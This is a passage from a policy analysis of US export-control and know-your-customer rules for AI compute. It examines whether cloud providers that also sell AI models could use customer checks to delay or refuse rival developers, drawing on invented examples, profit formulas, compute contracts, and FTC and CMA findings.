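The exemption depends on a provider's nationality, not its size, so CoreWeave benefits from it as much as Amazon does, and a Dutch or Japanese cloud in Johor has the same problem as Selat. Selat could avoid the problem by selling itself to an American company, or by leasing its building to Granite and letting Granite own the chips. Malaysia would still get its data centers, but American companies would control more of the compute inside them.

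The effect could be smaller. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". If an American developer that rents from Selat counts as the end user, the server maker might be able to ship chips for that developer without a license. BIS could clarify this after the comment period, and the answer would make a large difference to local neoclouds that serve American customers.

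The exemption has some basis in security. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed the country requirement to prevent diversion, and the US government can investigate and punish American companies more easily than foreign ones. Still, a US headquarters is only a rough guide to trustworthiness. Aivres, the server maker with links to the blacklisted company Inspur, is based in California, for example.

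### The Data Center Validated End User program

In October 2024 BIS tried a different approach, reviewing each data center operator individually. Under the program described in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), operators could apply for approval in advance, and exporters could then send chips to an approved data center without a separate license for each shipment. The program was open to data centers in any country where advanced chip imports from the US required a license, except countries under a US arms embargo. Operators did not need an American parent company.

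Approval required a great deal of work. An applicant had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented this, and disclose its dealings with blacklisted organizations. It also had to describe its physical security, cybersecurity, staff access, suppliers and planned uses of compute, and accept inspections by US officials. Its national government had to discuss assurances with the US government about how the technology would be used.

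Approved operators then reported to BIS every six months on the chips they had received, how they were using them, and how each customer was using its share. They could transfer chips within a country only to another of their own approved sites.

BIS expected only about ten applications and relied on an existing estimate of 29.4 minutes of paperwork per submission. That might be enough time to fill in the form, but it isn't enough to prepare the security plans. A company like Amazon could reuse documents from its other data centers, while a new neocloud would have to write most of them from scratch. The program therefore favored large operators more than the 2026 exemption does.

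The older program is better for Selat because a foreign company could earn approval through good security and honest customer records, provided its government cooperated. Under the 2026 exemption, Selat could have the best security in Malaysia and still need a license because of where it is headquartered. The older program also gives the US government better evidence of how carefully a company checks its customers, which can't be judged from a headquarters address.

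It's unclear whether Selat could use the program today, because the AI Diffusion Rule rewrote the program in January 2025 and BIS has since rescinded most of that rule.

### Whether a high threshold spares small providers

Supporters of customer checks reply that a high threshold protects most small companies. This is partly true of the remote access rule, whose limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. A provider with only 500 H100s can't exceed it from its own site, however many Chinese customers it has. The limit therefore spares nearly all web hosts and many university clusters.

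It spares few neoclouds. At the price in Megaspeed's records, about $245,000 for a server with eight H100s, 760 chips cost roughly $23 million, which is a lot for a web host but very little for a company that builds AI data centers.

A neocloud with 5,000 H100s could still comply easily if the limit applied to each customer separately. At most six customers could exceed the limit at the same time, so the neocloud could examine those few closely and ask the rest for much less information. But if BIS decides to count the chips of unrelated Chinese companies together, the neocloud needs to know the ultimate parent of every customer, including one that rents a single server. BIS could save small neoclouds more work by ruling out this combined count than by raising the limit slightly.

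The threshold also doesn't help Selat import chips. The country requirement appears to have no minimum order, so a Malaysian start-up that wants 100 chips needs a license, while Amazon can import 100,000 without one.

### Advantages in the cloud market and the model market

A provider that gains cloud business from these rules doesn't automatically gain in the market for AI models. If CoreWeave, an American cloud company, wins a contract that Selat would otherwise have won, it earns more money but has no model to promote. If Google wins the contract, its cloud business grows, but the customer may use Google's chips to build a better competitor to Gemini.

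The two markets are connected through a rival developer's alternatives. Suppose a developer could rent 20,000 chips in Southeast Asia from Granite, an American neocloud or Selat. If licensing delays push Selat out of large contracts, the developer still has the American neocloud. But if the neocloud is fully booked, only Granite is left, and Granite sells a competing model. Granite would then have the power to refuse the developer or overcharge it. Whether it would do so depends on how much rental income it would give up.

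Rival developers may have more choice in Asia for now, because data centers there have lost some Chinese customers due to the remote access rule. The risk of foreclosure is greater in data centers that have yet to be built. If American clouds can import chips freely while local companies wait for licenses, integrated providers could own more of the region's compute in a few years.

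## How an integrated provider could use customer checks against a rival

People worried that cloud companies might exploit their hold over customers before the AI boom. Benzina (2019) argued that when a few companies control infrastructure as a service (IaaS), they have reasons to do things that could hurt competitors in the many other markets that depend on it. For example, Netflix runs on Amazon's servers and competes with Prime Video.

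The legal scholars Sitaraman and Narechania (2023) made a similar argument about AI in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They were surprised that the debate over AI regulation had paid so little attention to market structure, since critical layers of the AI "stack" were already highly concentrated. The stack is the series of products an AI service depends on, from chips through cloud computing to models and the applications built on them. They warned that monopoly or oligopoly in these layers could discourage investment and innovation, harm users and threaten national security.

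Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe concentration both within layers of the AI industry, where few companies sell the same thing, as in cloud computing, and across them, where one company operates at several layers. Google, for example, designs AI chips, rents them out, trains Gemini on them and builds Gemini into its search engine. A provider with few competitors can hurt a customer by withholding supply, and it may profit from doing so if it also sells competing models. Narechania and Sitaraman trace the concentration to the technology itself, which suggests that new competitors won't quickly remove it.

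Ownership ties make it harder for a developer to find a neutral supplier. Ramzanali (2025) points out that Nvidia has begun offering cloud services, has invested in the neocloud CoreWeave and is becoming one of OpenAI's largest investors. An OpenAI competitor that moves to CoreWeave would still be renting from a company whose investor and chip supplier, Nvidia, has a stake in OpenAI. Nvidia's conflict of interest is weaker than Google's, because Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone and would lose sales if its other customers shrank.

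The argument so far concerns cloud power in general. Ramzanali recommends customer checks alongside competition rules, and the reply in Issues that supports the checks gives only security reasons and doesn't discuss rival developers. The claim that a provider could use the checks to foreclose a rival is an inference from the general argument and the text of the rules. It concerns what a provider could do and might gain, rather than how providers have behaved.

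### What a provider learns about a rival

A provider already knows a lot about a customer that rents tens of thousands of chips. The rules would add to that knowledge unevenly:

| Source of information | Size of a training run | Timing | Purpose | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rental contract | An upper limit, from the number of chips and hours | Start and length of the rental | Whatever the customer volunteers | Whatever the provider asks for |
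| Identity check (2024 proposal) | No | Login times only | No | Anyone with control or at least 25% |
| Training report (2024 proposal) | Estimated number of operations | Expected start and finish | Only that the model might help with hacking | Repeats the identity details |
| Remote access rule | Total performance of the chips | No | Whether the chips run a recommender system | Any owners in the listed countries |

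The training report would be the most useful to a competitor. Tejo Modelos, the invented Lisbon developer, is renting 110,000 chips from Granite Cloud starting on September 1. From the order alone, Granite couldn't tell whether Tejo was planning one big training run, several small ones or a chatbot with many more users. From the report, due in mid-June, Granite would learn that Tejo is planning a single run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations that will last about 53 days. Granite would then know four months ahead that Tejo should finish around October 24, and it could make a reasonable guess at how strong the new model will be. It could bring its own launch forward to early October, or spend September offering Tejo's likely customers a discount on annual contracts.

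The rules reveal less about a customer's purpose. Neither part of the 2024 proposal would require a provider to ask what product the customer is building. But under the remote access rule, a data center operator applying for a license on behalf of a Chinese customer would have to find out what the customer wants the chips for and tell BIS.

A provider could also use ownership records to learn about a rival's new investors. If a developer sold 30% of itself to a new investor, the 2024 proposal would require it to tell its provider, perhaps before the deal became public. That information would interest a company like Amazon or Google, which also invests in AI developers.

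The January 2024 proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security would also give providers a reason to watch their customers' machines more closely. Each provider would have to describe to the Commerce Department the software and other tools it used to detect large training runs. If a developer objected to a competing provider monitoring traffic inside its cluster, the provider could answer that the government expects it to.

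The visiting fellow who replied to Ramzanali sees customer checks as partly "formalizing what providers already do". That seems right for the largest customers. A provider that builds a data center for one developer has discussed dates, networking and cooling with it for months, so the training report would add little. The checks would probably reveal more about medium-sized developers, especially those that rent through a reseller. A foreign developer might choose a reseller to keep its plans from Google or Microsoft, but its training report would still go through the American provider.

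### A legal reason to delay or refuse

An American provider can usually turn away a new customer without giving a reason. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. It is therefore unclear why a provider would need a customer check as an excuse to refuse a rival.

The excuse of complying with customer-check rules matters more when the rival is already a customer. US antitrust law generally lets a firm refuse to deal with its rivals. The best-known exception is Aspen Skiing, a 1985 Supreme Court case in which a large ski company ended a profitable joint ski pass with a smaller rival and could not show a good business reason for it. Complying with a security law is a good business reason. Under the contract, a provider that simply stopped supplying chips would probably owe damages, but it might owe nothing if it suspended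 the account to obey the law.

The 2024 proposal would let the provider decide how to handle a failed check. If the provider was still unsure of a company's identity after its first attempt, it would have to look into the individuals behind the account, including owners and signatories, so it could extend a check just by remaining unsure.

Suppose Tejo's Brazilian investor sells its 30% share to a fund in Luxembourg in July. Granite has to verify the new owner. The fund names its manager but won't name its own investors, so Granite limits Tejo to the 20 servers it already uses for testing. On August 20 the fund sends more documents. Granite asks for certified translations, and then for evidence of where the fund's money came from. Tejo starts training on November 1, two months late.

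An honest compliance officer might have done all of this, so Granite's file on Tejo would look much the same whether or not Granite meant to hinder a rival. Granite's managers might not even need to give an improper instruction, because they could tell the compliance department to be thorough while leaving it short of staff.

A provider exempted from the identity checks would keep much the same freedom. Under its abuse-prevention program, it would have to respond to "red flags", which the proposal defines as activity that indicates the "possible existence" of hacking or similar misuse. Permitted responses include monitoring the customer more closely, refusing a new account, and suspending or closing an existing one. The provider would choose the red flags that suit its business, subject to government review of the program.

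Commerce would have some ways to spot abuse. Providers would have to track failed identity checks, record how they resolved each one and tell Commerce how many times they refused to open an account. But that count wouldn't show whether any of the refused companies competed with the provider. To find out, Commerce would have to ask for the individual records, and it would mainly be looking for providers whose checks were too lax.

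The proposal does consider competition in one setting. Before the Secretary of Commerce imposed a special measure, such as a ban on accounts from a particular country, the government would have to consider whether the measure would put *providers* at a significant competitive disadvantage and how it would affect the legitimate business of the foreign person or country concerned. A provider that refused a customer under its own program would not have to weigh anything similar.

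The remote access rule gives providers a different kind of discretion, because above its compute limit the data center's owner or operator needs the license. A Chinese developer therefore depends on that company to make a good case to BIS, and a company that sells a competing model has little reason to do so. American officials may not mind this much, since the rule exists to restrict Chinese developers. They should mind more if a provider used doubts about a small Chinese shareholder to delay a French or Korean developer that BIS did not want to restrict.

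### Costs that the provider's own team avoids

A company can gain an advantage by raising its competitors' costs, even if it never refuses to supply them. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Customer checks could put rivals at this kind of disadvantage without anyone planning it, because the provider's own AI team doesn't go through them.

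The 2024 proposal defines a customer as someone who "contracts with an IaaS provider" for an account. Google's Gemini team would not count as a customer under this definition, because Google can give it more chips without a contract. If a provider ran its AI business as a separate company with its own cloud contract, that company would count as a customer. But if the company were American and had only American beneficial owners, the rules would stop applying to it after the first check.

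The paperwork for a check costs a large developer little, but not knowing how long the check will take costs it more. If approval could take two days or two months, the developer has to apply early, and may have to pay its researchers to wait or rent spare chips elsewhere. The provider's own team can move 10,000 chips from one project to another without that wait. A rival that spreads its work over three clouds to protect itself has to pass three checks and give details of its plans to three companies, some of which may also be competitors.

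Under the 2024 proposal, an American rival with only American beneficial owners would also leave the scheme early, so the disadvantage falls mainly on foreign developers and American ones with a large foreign investor. The remote access rule's ownership questions apply to every customer, but a company with simple ownership should be able to answer them quickly.

### Limits on what providers may do with the records

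The record-keeping section of the 2024 proposal would let only employees with a need to know see customer records. A regulator could reasonably say that the manager of the provider's own competing AI model has no need to know a customer's training dates.

That limit has several gaps.

The section limits who can see a record, but not how they use it. An executive who oversees both cloud capacity and AI products might need to see Tejo's order, and the section doesn't forbid that executive from using the order's details to plan Granite's next model.

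The ban on sharing records with outsiders also has a wide exception. It applies "except insofar as such access is otherwise consistent with this subpart or lawful". Read literally, this exception would let a provider share a record whenever no other law forbade it. This matters when a provider owns part of an AI developer, because the developer is an outside company that might want to see its competitors' plans.

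American customers may lose the protection altogether, because the rest of the proposal stops applying once the provider finds that a customer and all its beneficial owners are American. The protection arguably still covers records the provider collected for that first check, but the text isn't clear. Commerce seems to have noticed that providers would be left with these records, since it asked for comments on whether they should have to delete them securely.

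An exemption would free a provider from the identity checks and the need-to-know limit, but not from the training reports. An exempt provider would apparently keep collecting the most sensitive information about foreign rivals without the limit that applies to other providers. I doubt Commerce intended this, and it could fix the problem with one sentence in a final rule.

The limit also covers only records that a provider creates or maintains because of the proposal. It doesn't cover ordinary contracts, chip orders or monthly bills, from which a provider can already infer a lot about a customer.

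In its summary of the remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions no limit on how a data center may use what it learns about its customers' owners. A developer could still rely on other protections, such as a confidentiality clause in its contract.

### When a refusal pays

A provider that could foreclose a rival might still prefer the rent. The simple calculation in the opening section compared the rental profit with the value of the customers who would switch. A fuller version takes account of the rival's alternatives. Over one year, refusal pays when

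(1 − *s*) × *R* × *d* × *m* > *M*

where

- *s* is the share of the lost compute that the rival can replace elsewhere
- *R* is the rival's revenue (in the simpler version, R stood for the rental profit)
- *d* is the share of the rival's lost sales that goes to the provider
- *m* is the provider's profit margin on those sales
- *M* is the profit the provider loses on the compute contract.

The formula assumes that the provider supplies all of the rival's compute and that the rival's sales fall in proportion to the compute it can't replace.

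Suppose, using invented figures, that the rival has revenue of $20 billion, the provider's margin is 50%, and the contract earns the provider a profit of $3 billion. If the provider refuses to supply the rival, the rival can replace 70% of its compute, and a quarter of its lost sales go to the provider. The rival then loses 30% of its sales, or $6 billion. The provider gains $1.5 billion of those sales and earns $0.75 billion on them, but it loses the $3 billion from the contract, so refusal leaves it $2.25 billion worse off.

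Now suppose the rival can't replace any of the compute, and half its lost sales go to the provider. The provider gains $10 billion in sales and earns $5 billion on them, which is $2 billion more than it gave up.

The table shows the provider's net gain or loss, in billions of dollars, for these and some other invented cases:

| Share of compute the rival can replace | 25% of lost sales go to the provider | 50% | 75% |
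|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.50 | +2.00 | +4.50 |
| 40% | −1.50 | 0 | +1.50 |
| 70% | −2.25 | −1.50 | −0.75 |

With these figures, refusal is never profitable if the rival can replace 70% of its compute. Even if every lost sale went to the provider, it would only break even. Refusal is also never profitable if only a quarter of the lost sales go to the provider, even when the rival can't replace any of its compute. For refusal to be profitable, the rival must have few alternatives for compute, and the provider must have a model that the rival's customers would choose. If people rarely pick a company's models as their second choice, most of the customers the rival loses would go to other developers, however large the company's cloud is.

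A chip shortage lowers *s* because the rival finds it harder to replace its compute. It also lowers *M* because the provider can more easily rent the same chips to another customer. If the provider recovered 90% of the lost profit this way, *M* would be only $0.3 billion, and refusal would be profitable even in the first example, where refusal earned it $0.75 billion. When chips are plentiful, both numbers rise.

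The assumption about sales probably makes refusal look too attractive in the first year. A developer that loses a third of its chips will first cut free users and research projects, which bring in less money, so it will turn away less than a third of its paying customers. But if it cuts research, its next model may be worse, and the provider could gain customers for years afterwards, which a one-year calculation leaves out.

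The formula so far does not depend on a KYC rule. The rule matters because it could lower the further costs of refusing a rival. After an open refusal, the rival may sue, and other developers may move to a provider they trust more. If these costs came to $2.5 billion in the profitable example above, they would turn the provider's $2 billion gain into a $0.5 billion loss. If customers and courts accepted a security explanation, the costs might fall to $0.5 billion, and refusal would leave the provider $1.5 billion better off. A customer check can therefore lower the cost of refusal even if it does not make the provider more powerful, and this is the most important step in the foreclosure argument.

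Using customer checks against a rival depends on how convincing the provider's explanation is. Few people would believe Google if it said it had new doubts about who owns Anthropic. They might believe the same claim about a two-year-old developer in Singapore with a Cayman Islands fund among its shareholders, so smaller and less familiar rivals are probably more exposed than famous ones.

### How a stake in the rival changes the answer

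A provider that owns part of the rival loses money when the rival does. If the provider owns a share *k* of the rival, and the rival earns the same profit margin on its sales, refusal pays when

(1 − *s*) × *R* × *m* × (*d* − *k*) > *M*.

Each percentage point of the rival that the provider owns offsets the gain from one percentage point of the rival's lost sales switching to the provider. In the example where refusal is profitable, the rival has no alternative and half its lost sales go to the provider. Refusal is no longer profitable there once the provider's stake reaches 20%.

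Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic is below that line, but it would rise above it, to 23.6%, if Amazon converted all its notes. In the invented example, a provider gains about $0.5 billion by refusing if its stake is 14.6%, but loses about $0.4 billion if its stake is 23.6%. The example does not measure Amazon's real profits, but a stake of this size could plausibly change a provider's decision.

The same stake gives the provider a reason to hurt *other* developers, though usually a weak one. Suppose a provider has no model of its own and holds 14.6% of a developer that would pick up half the refused rival's sales. If that developer earns an extra $5 billion, the provider's share is $0.73 billion, which is less than the $3 billion in rent it would give up by refusing the rival.

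### Why delay can pay when refusal doesn't

A rival developer that is refused compute will start looking for other chips the same day, but one told that its security review is nearly finished may wait. Delay therefore lets the provider keep the customer, and it can keep *s* low for a while even if the rival has good alternatives in the long run.

Go back to the first example, in which refusal earned the provider $0.75 billion and lost it $3 billion. This time the rival's contract is up for renewal, and a review of its owners holds up the new contract for three months. The rival normally earns $5 billion in that time. It can't arrange another large cluster so quickly, so it loses all of those sales, and a quarter of them go to the provider:

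$5 billion × 25% × 50% = $0.625 billion.

The provider would have earned $0.75 billion in profit from three months of rent. If it rents the chips to others for a few weeks at a time and recovers two thirds of that, it loses $0.25 billion. Even after that loss, the delay leaves it $0.375 billion better off, and the rival then signs the new contract. If the chips stood idle instead, the provider would lose $0.125 billion overall, so this strategy also works best in a shortage. If the provider held a 14.6% stake in the rival, nearly all of the gain would disappear.

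A provider would more realistically delay only an expansion, such as the extra chips a developer needs to launch a new model, because holding up a $20 billion company's entire supply for three months would attract attention. The provider would gain less from the smaller delay but could explain it much more easily. A training report would make the delay more effective because it gives the planned dates of the run, and a month's delay can hurt more just before a launch than at any other time.

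A provider can probably use a slow check against the same customer only once or twice. After that, a sensible developer will start its next check much earlier, or arrange to get chips from another cloud before its contract runs out.

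## Evidence on whether integrated providers shut out rival developers

During 2026, integrated providers rented more and more compute to rival developers. Sceptics of the foreclosure argument cite this trend. They argue that providers earn too much from rivals to want to cut them off, and that a rival that was cut off could buy compute elsewhere.

SpaceX is the best example of the first point. According to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026), it makes more than half its money by renting compute to those two companies and has pushed some of its own AI projects aside. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told an investment conference in November that SpaceX was getting $50 billion a year in revenue from an investment of $35 billion, according to *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网. Few companies would risk that much revenue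 by shutting out rivals to win some extra customers for their own model, in this case Grok.

Anthropic's purchases support the second point. In July 2026 it agreed to buy up to two gigawatts of chip capacity from AMD (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026). In August it signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Volta, a cloud company that had just launched (Stanciuc, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, 2026). Axios reported that when Anthropic ran short of compute in spring 2026, SpaceX agreed to supply more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month.

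OpenAI also buys compute from several providers, including Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and, since 2025, Google. Google sold compute to OpenAI even though ChatGPT threatens Google's search business, which gave Google about as strong a motive to refuse a customer as any provider could have.

### The main contracts between competitors

Anthropic competes with Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft, and by late October 2026 it had pledged at least $389.9 billion to them, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

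The table gives the main terms. The terms for Anthropic's three big clouds come from its amended prospectus, as summarized in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told investors about their agreements, and *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports Google's terms from a SpaceX filing. The OpenAI figures are totals that the companies announced between September 2025 and February 2026, so they are less firm than the minimums in Anthropic's prospectus.

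| Supplier and customer | Size | Duration | Exit terms and exclusivity | Supplier's stake in the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall; not exclusive | 13.4% |
| Amazon and Anthropic | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall and can cancel only for a serious breach by Amazon; not exclusive | 14.6%, or 23.6% if Amazon converts all its notes |
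| Microsoft and Anthropic | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel for a breach, or cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered; not exclusive | Agreed in 2025 to invest up to $5 billion |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027; not exclusive | None disclosed |
| SpaceX and Google | $920 million a month | Not stated | Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027; not exclusive | None disclosed |
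| Microsoft and OpenAI | $250 billion | Not stated | Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025 | About 27% at the end of 2025 |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $38 billion, then another $100 billion | Seven years, then eight for the expansion | Not exclusive | Agreed in 2026 to invest up to $50 billion |
| Oracle and OpenAI | More than $300 billion | About five years | Not exclusive | None disclosed |

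Oracle develops no leading model, so its contract belongs in the table only as an example of buying elsewhere.

None of these suppliers now appears to have an exclusive right to its customer's business, but Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. From then until October, it could match any other supplier's offer of new capacity. Microsoft gave up these rights while it was building its own models. This suggests that an integrated provider doesn't always tighten its restrictions on a rival, though few developers have as much bargaining power as OpenAI.

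Amazon sells its own Nova models while it supplies cloud compute to Anthropic. If Claude became scarce, some customers might switch to Nova. The share of Anthropic's lost sales that Amazon could win this way is one factor in whether Amazon has an incentive to restrict Anthropic's compute.

Amazon also makes money when Claude does well. It had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 2026, and cloud providers' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, up from 11% in 2023 (Rowan (2026), in *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option*). If Amazon withheld chips from Anthropic, it would hurt a product that its own cloud customers buy. But because so much of Anthropic's revenue comes through these marketplaces, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could also hurt Anthropic without limiting its compute, by promoting other models to their cloud customers.

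Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the three clouds could "prioritize their own compute needs" and "gain insight" into its plans that might inform their strategies (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not evidence that any of this has happened. But Anthropic is also spending money to address the problem. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years to lease chips in dedicated data centers that partners build and run. It also expects the plan to save money, so distrust of its suppliers explains only part of the spending.

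### SpaceX's hold over Anthropic

Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is running. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year combined. At that rate, SpaceX would be Anthropic's largest supplier, and it is also the one that can end its agreements most easily. SpaceX can first give notice in January 2027 on one agreement and in March on the other, so Anthropic could lose the first by early April and the second by the end of May.

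SpaceX had trouble with slow connections and mismatched chips when it tried to link its Colossus 1 data center to its others, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX therefore gave up little of its own AI work by renting Colossus 1 to a competitor.

Musk has made conflicting statements about what might end the arrangement. In May 2026 he warned that SpaceX could take the compute back if capacity became "super tight" (Jain (2026), in *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*). He also claimed the right to take it back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Of all the public statements by these suppliers, that claim comes closest to a competitor asserting a right to refuse compute on safety grounds. Fortune (2026) noted that this condition was not in the press release, and it is unclear whether the contract contains it. Willison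 (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. In July, however, Musk promised on social media never to cut Anthropic off in a way that hurt it badly, "even as a competitor", as the Miami Herald reported, though Anthropic couldn't easily enforce that promise in court.

SpaceX's letter to US securities regulators in June is better evidence. The regulators had asked whether SpaceX should publish its agreements with Anthropic, which it would have to do if its business depended on them. SpaceX answered that if the agreements ended, it could easily rent the chips to others because of the shortage. SpaceX had a legal reason to play down its dependence, but if its answer was accurate, the sceptics' first point is weaker, because the rental income protects Anthropic only if SpaceX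 would lose it by cutting Anthropic off.

Even so, refusing to supply Anthropic would help Grok only if Claude's customers switched to it, and many would probably choose ChatGPT or Gemini. SpaceX is more likely to raise the price than to refuse. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested in November that SpaceX could end the agreements during a shortage and offer new ones at two to three times the price, which Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. Musk replied that the exit clause works both ways, because SpaceX would earn less if compute became cheap.

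Palihapitiya's numbers look too high. Doubling the price would bring it to $6.2 billion a month, more than Anthropic's revenue of about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic would more likely use fewer chips than pay that for all of them. A smaller increase is plausible, but it wouldn't necessarily be foreclosure, since a provider with no AI model of its own would also charge more in a shortage.

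So far Anthropic and SpaceX have become more closely tied. Their original contract was for $1.25 billion a month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October they had more than doubled the monthly amount and moved the earliest date for giving notice from about August 2026 to January 2027.

### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has examined contracts like these. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information, using its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In January 2025 its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

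The staff found that the cloud companies had received large equity stakes and, in some cases, a share of the developer's revenue. They also had various rights to be consulted, to control some decisions or to be the developer's exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. In return, the developers got compute, often at a discount.

The report raised three concerns. The partnerships might make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, they might make it more expensive for the developers in them to switch cloud providers, and they gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others couldn't get. So a provider that has invested in a developer may already know about its finances and models, far more than an identity check would reveal.

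The staff described what could happen but did not find that a provider had withheld compute from a rival or misused that rival's information. The study covered only developers with powerful backers, so it left out start-ups that failed to get chips from any of the three clouds.

The study is partly out of date because OpenAI and Anthropic have since added many suppliers. The FTC has not brought a public case against any of the three partnerships. Press reports since November 2024 describe a broad FTC investigation of Microsoft that includes its cloud and AI businesses, so the agency may have learned more than it has published.

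### The UK's cloud findings and partnership decisions

The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found stronger evidence of market power, though it studied the cloud as a whole rather than AI chips. In its final decision, published in July 2025, it put Amazon's and Microsoft's shares of the UK market for infrastructure as a service (IaaS) at 30% to 40% each, with Google far behind. Fewer than 1% of customers switched providers each year, which the CMA blamed on technical obstacles and the fees providers charge for moving data out. It concluded that competition was not working well. It also found that Microsoft's software licensing put rival clouds at a disadvantage.

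Transfer fees probably matter little to an AI developer. At five cents a gigabyte, a typical list price for large volumes, moving ten petabytes of training data would cost $500,000. A developer that rents 1,000 chips at $5 an hour pays that much in about four days. Switching clouds is also much harder for a bank with hundreds of connected applications in one cloud than for a developer with a few large files and one very large job.

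The technical obstacles are more serious. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, called TPUs and Trainium respectively, and software written for one kind of chip needs a lot of work before it runs well on another. Anthropic has built a system that divides its work among four kinds of chip, but it says this took years of significant investment, so a two-year-old developer is unlikely to have such a system.

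The CMA's inquiry group recommended that the authority consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules on each company. In March 2026 the CMA chose a lighter approach for the cloud. Amazon and Microsoft agreed to changes in transfer fees and in how well their services work with others, and the CMA decided to investigate Microsoft's business software instead. Neither step deals with a provider that refuses to rent AI chips to a competitor.

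The CMA also examined five AI partnerships under its merger rules:

- In May 2024, it decided that Microsoft's small investment in the French developer Mistral did not qualify for review.
- In September 2024, it cleared Microsoft's hiring of most of the team at Inflection, another developer.
- The same month, it decided that it could not review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK business was too small.
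- In November 2024, it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.
- In March 2025, it found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not moved up to controlling it, partly because OpenAI had come to rely less on Microsoft for compute.

Only the Inflection decision considered whether the deal would harm competition, so these decisions don't prove that the partnerships are harmless, although people sometimes cite them as proof. The CMA closed the other cases earlier because it found no merger it could review, and it warned that its OpenAI decision did not rule out competition concerns. The reason it gave in the Amazon case would probably not hold today. The UK revenue threshold at the time was £70 million a year, and Anthropic's worldwide revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so it would pass that threshold even if only 1% of its sales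 were in the UK.

### Refusals on record

The clearest refusals in the AI industry concern access to models, and Anthropic made several of them. In June 2025 it cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf, a coding software company, had less than five days' notice, according to its chief executive. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to save it for lasting customers. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

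This case supports part of the foreclosure argument. Anthropic stopped supplying Windsurf because of who was about to own it, and could also point to a shortage. If Kaplan had mentioned only the shortage, outsiders would have had trouble telling that ownership was also a reason. But Anthropic was selling access to a model, which Windsurf could partly replace straight away with Gemini or other models, whereas a developer that loses a cluster of 50,000 chips may need months to find another. Neither this case nor Anthropic's withdrawal of OpenAI's own access to Claude two months later involved a customer check required by law. Anthropic said it withdrew OpenAI's access because of violations of its terms of service.

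In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places it doesn't serve, such as China. It applied the rule wherever the customer was based, much as BIS looks at a customer's ultimate parent. Anthropic gave a security reason, that such companies might have to share data with their governments, and a competitive one, that they might use Claude to help build competing models. An ownership check can therefore serve both purposes. But no law required this one, and Anthropic stated the competitive reason openly, so it is a poor example of a security rule used as a pretext. It also isn't evidence of whether a cloud provider would treat a French or Korean developer the same way.

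The best example of a sudden cutoff on compliance grounds comes from outside AI. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns about 49%, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Microsoft doesn't refine oil, so it wasn't trying to weaken a competitor. It seems to have acted out of caution, as companies that fear a penalty often do. A cloud provider could treat an AI developer with an unusual shareholder the same way.

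As of early December 2026, there is no documented case of a cloud provider using a KYC rule to refuse, delay or worsen service to a rival AI developer. This is weaker evidence against the danger than it may seem, because few providers had a detailed legal duty to cite before the remote access rule, which has been in force for less than three weeks. The 2024 proposal, under which providers would have collected the most useful information, never took effect.

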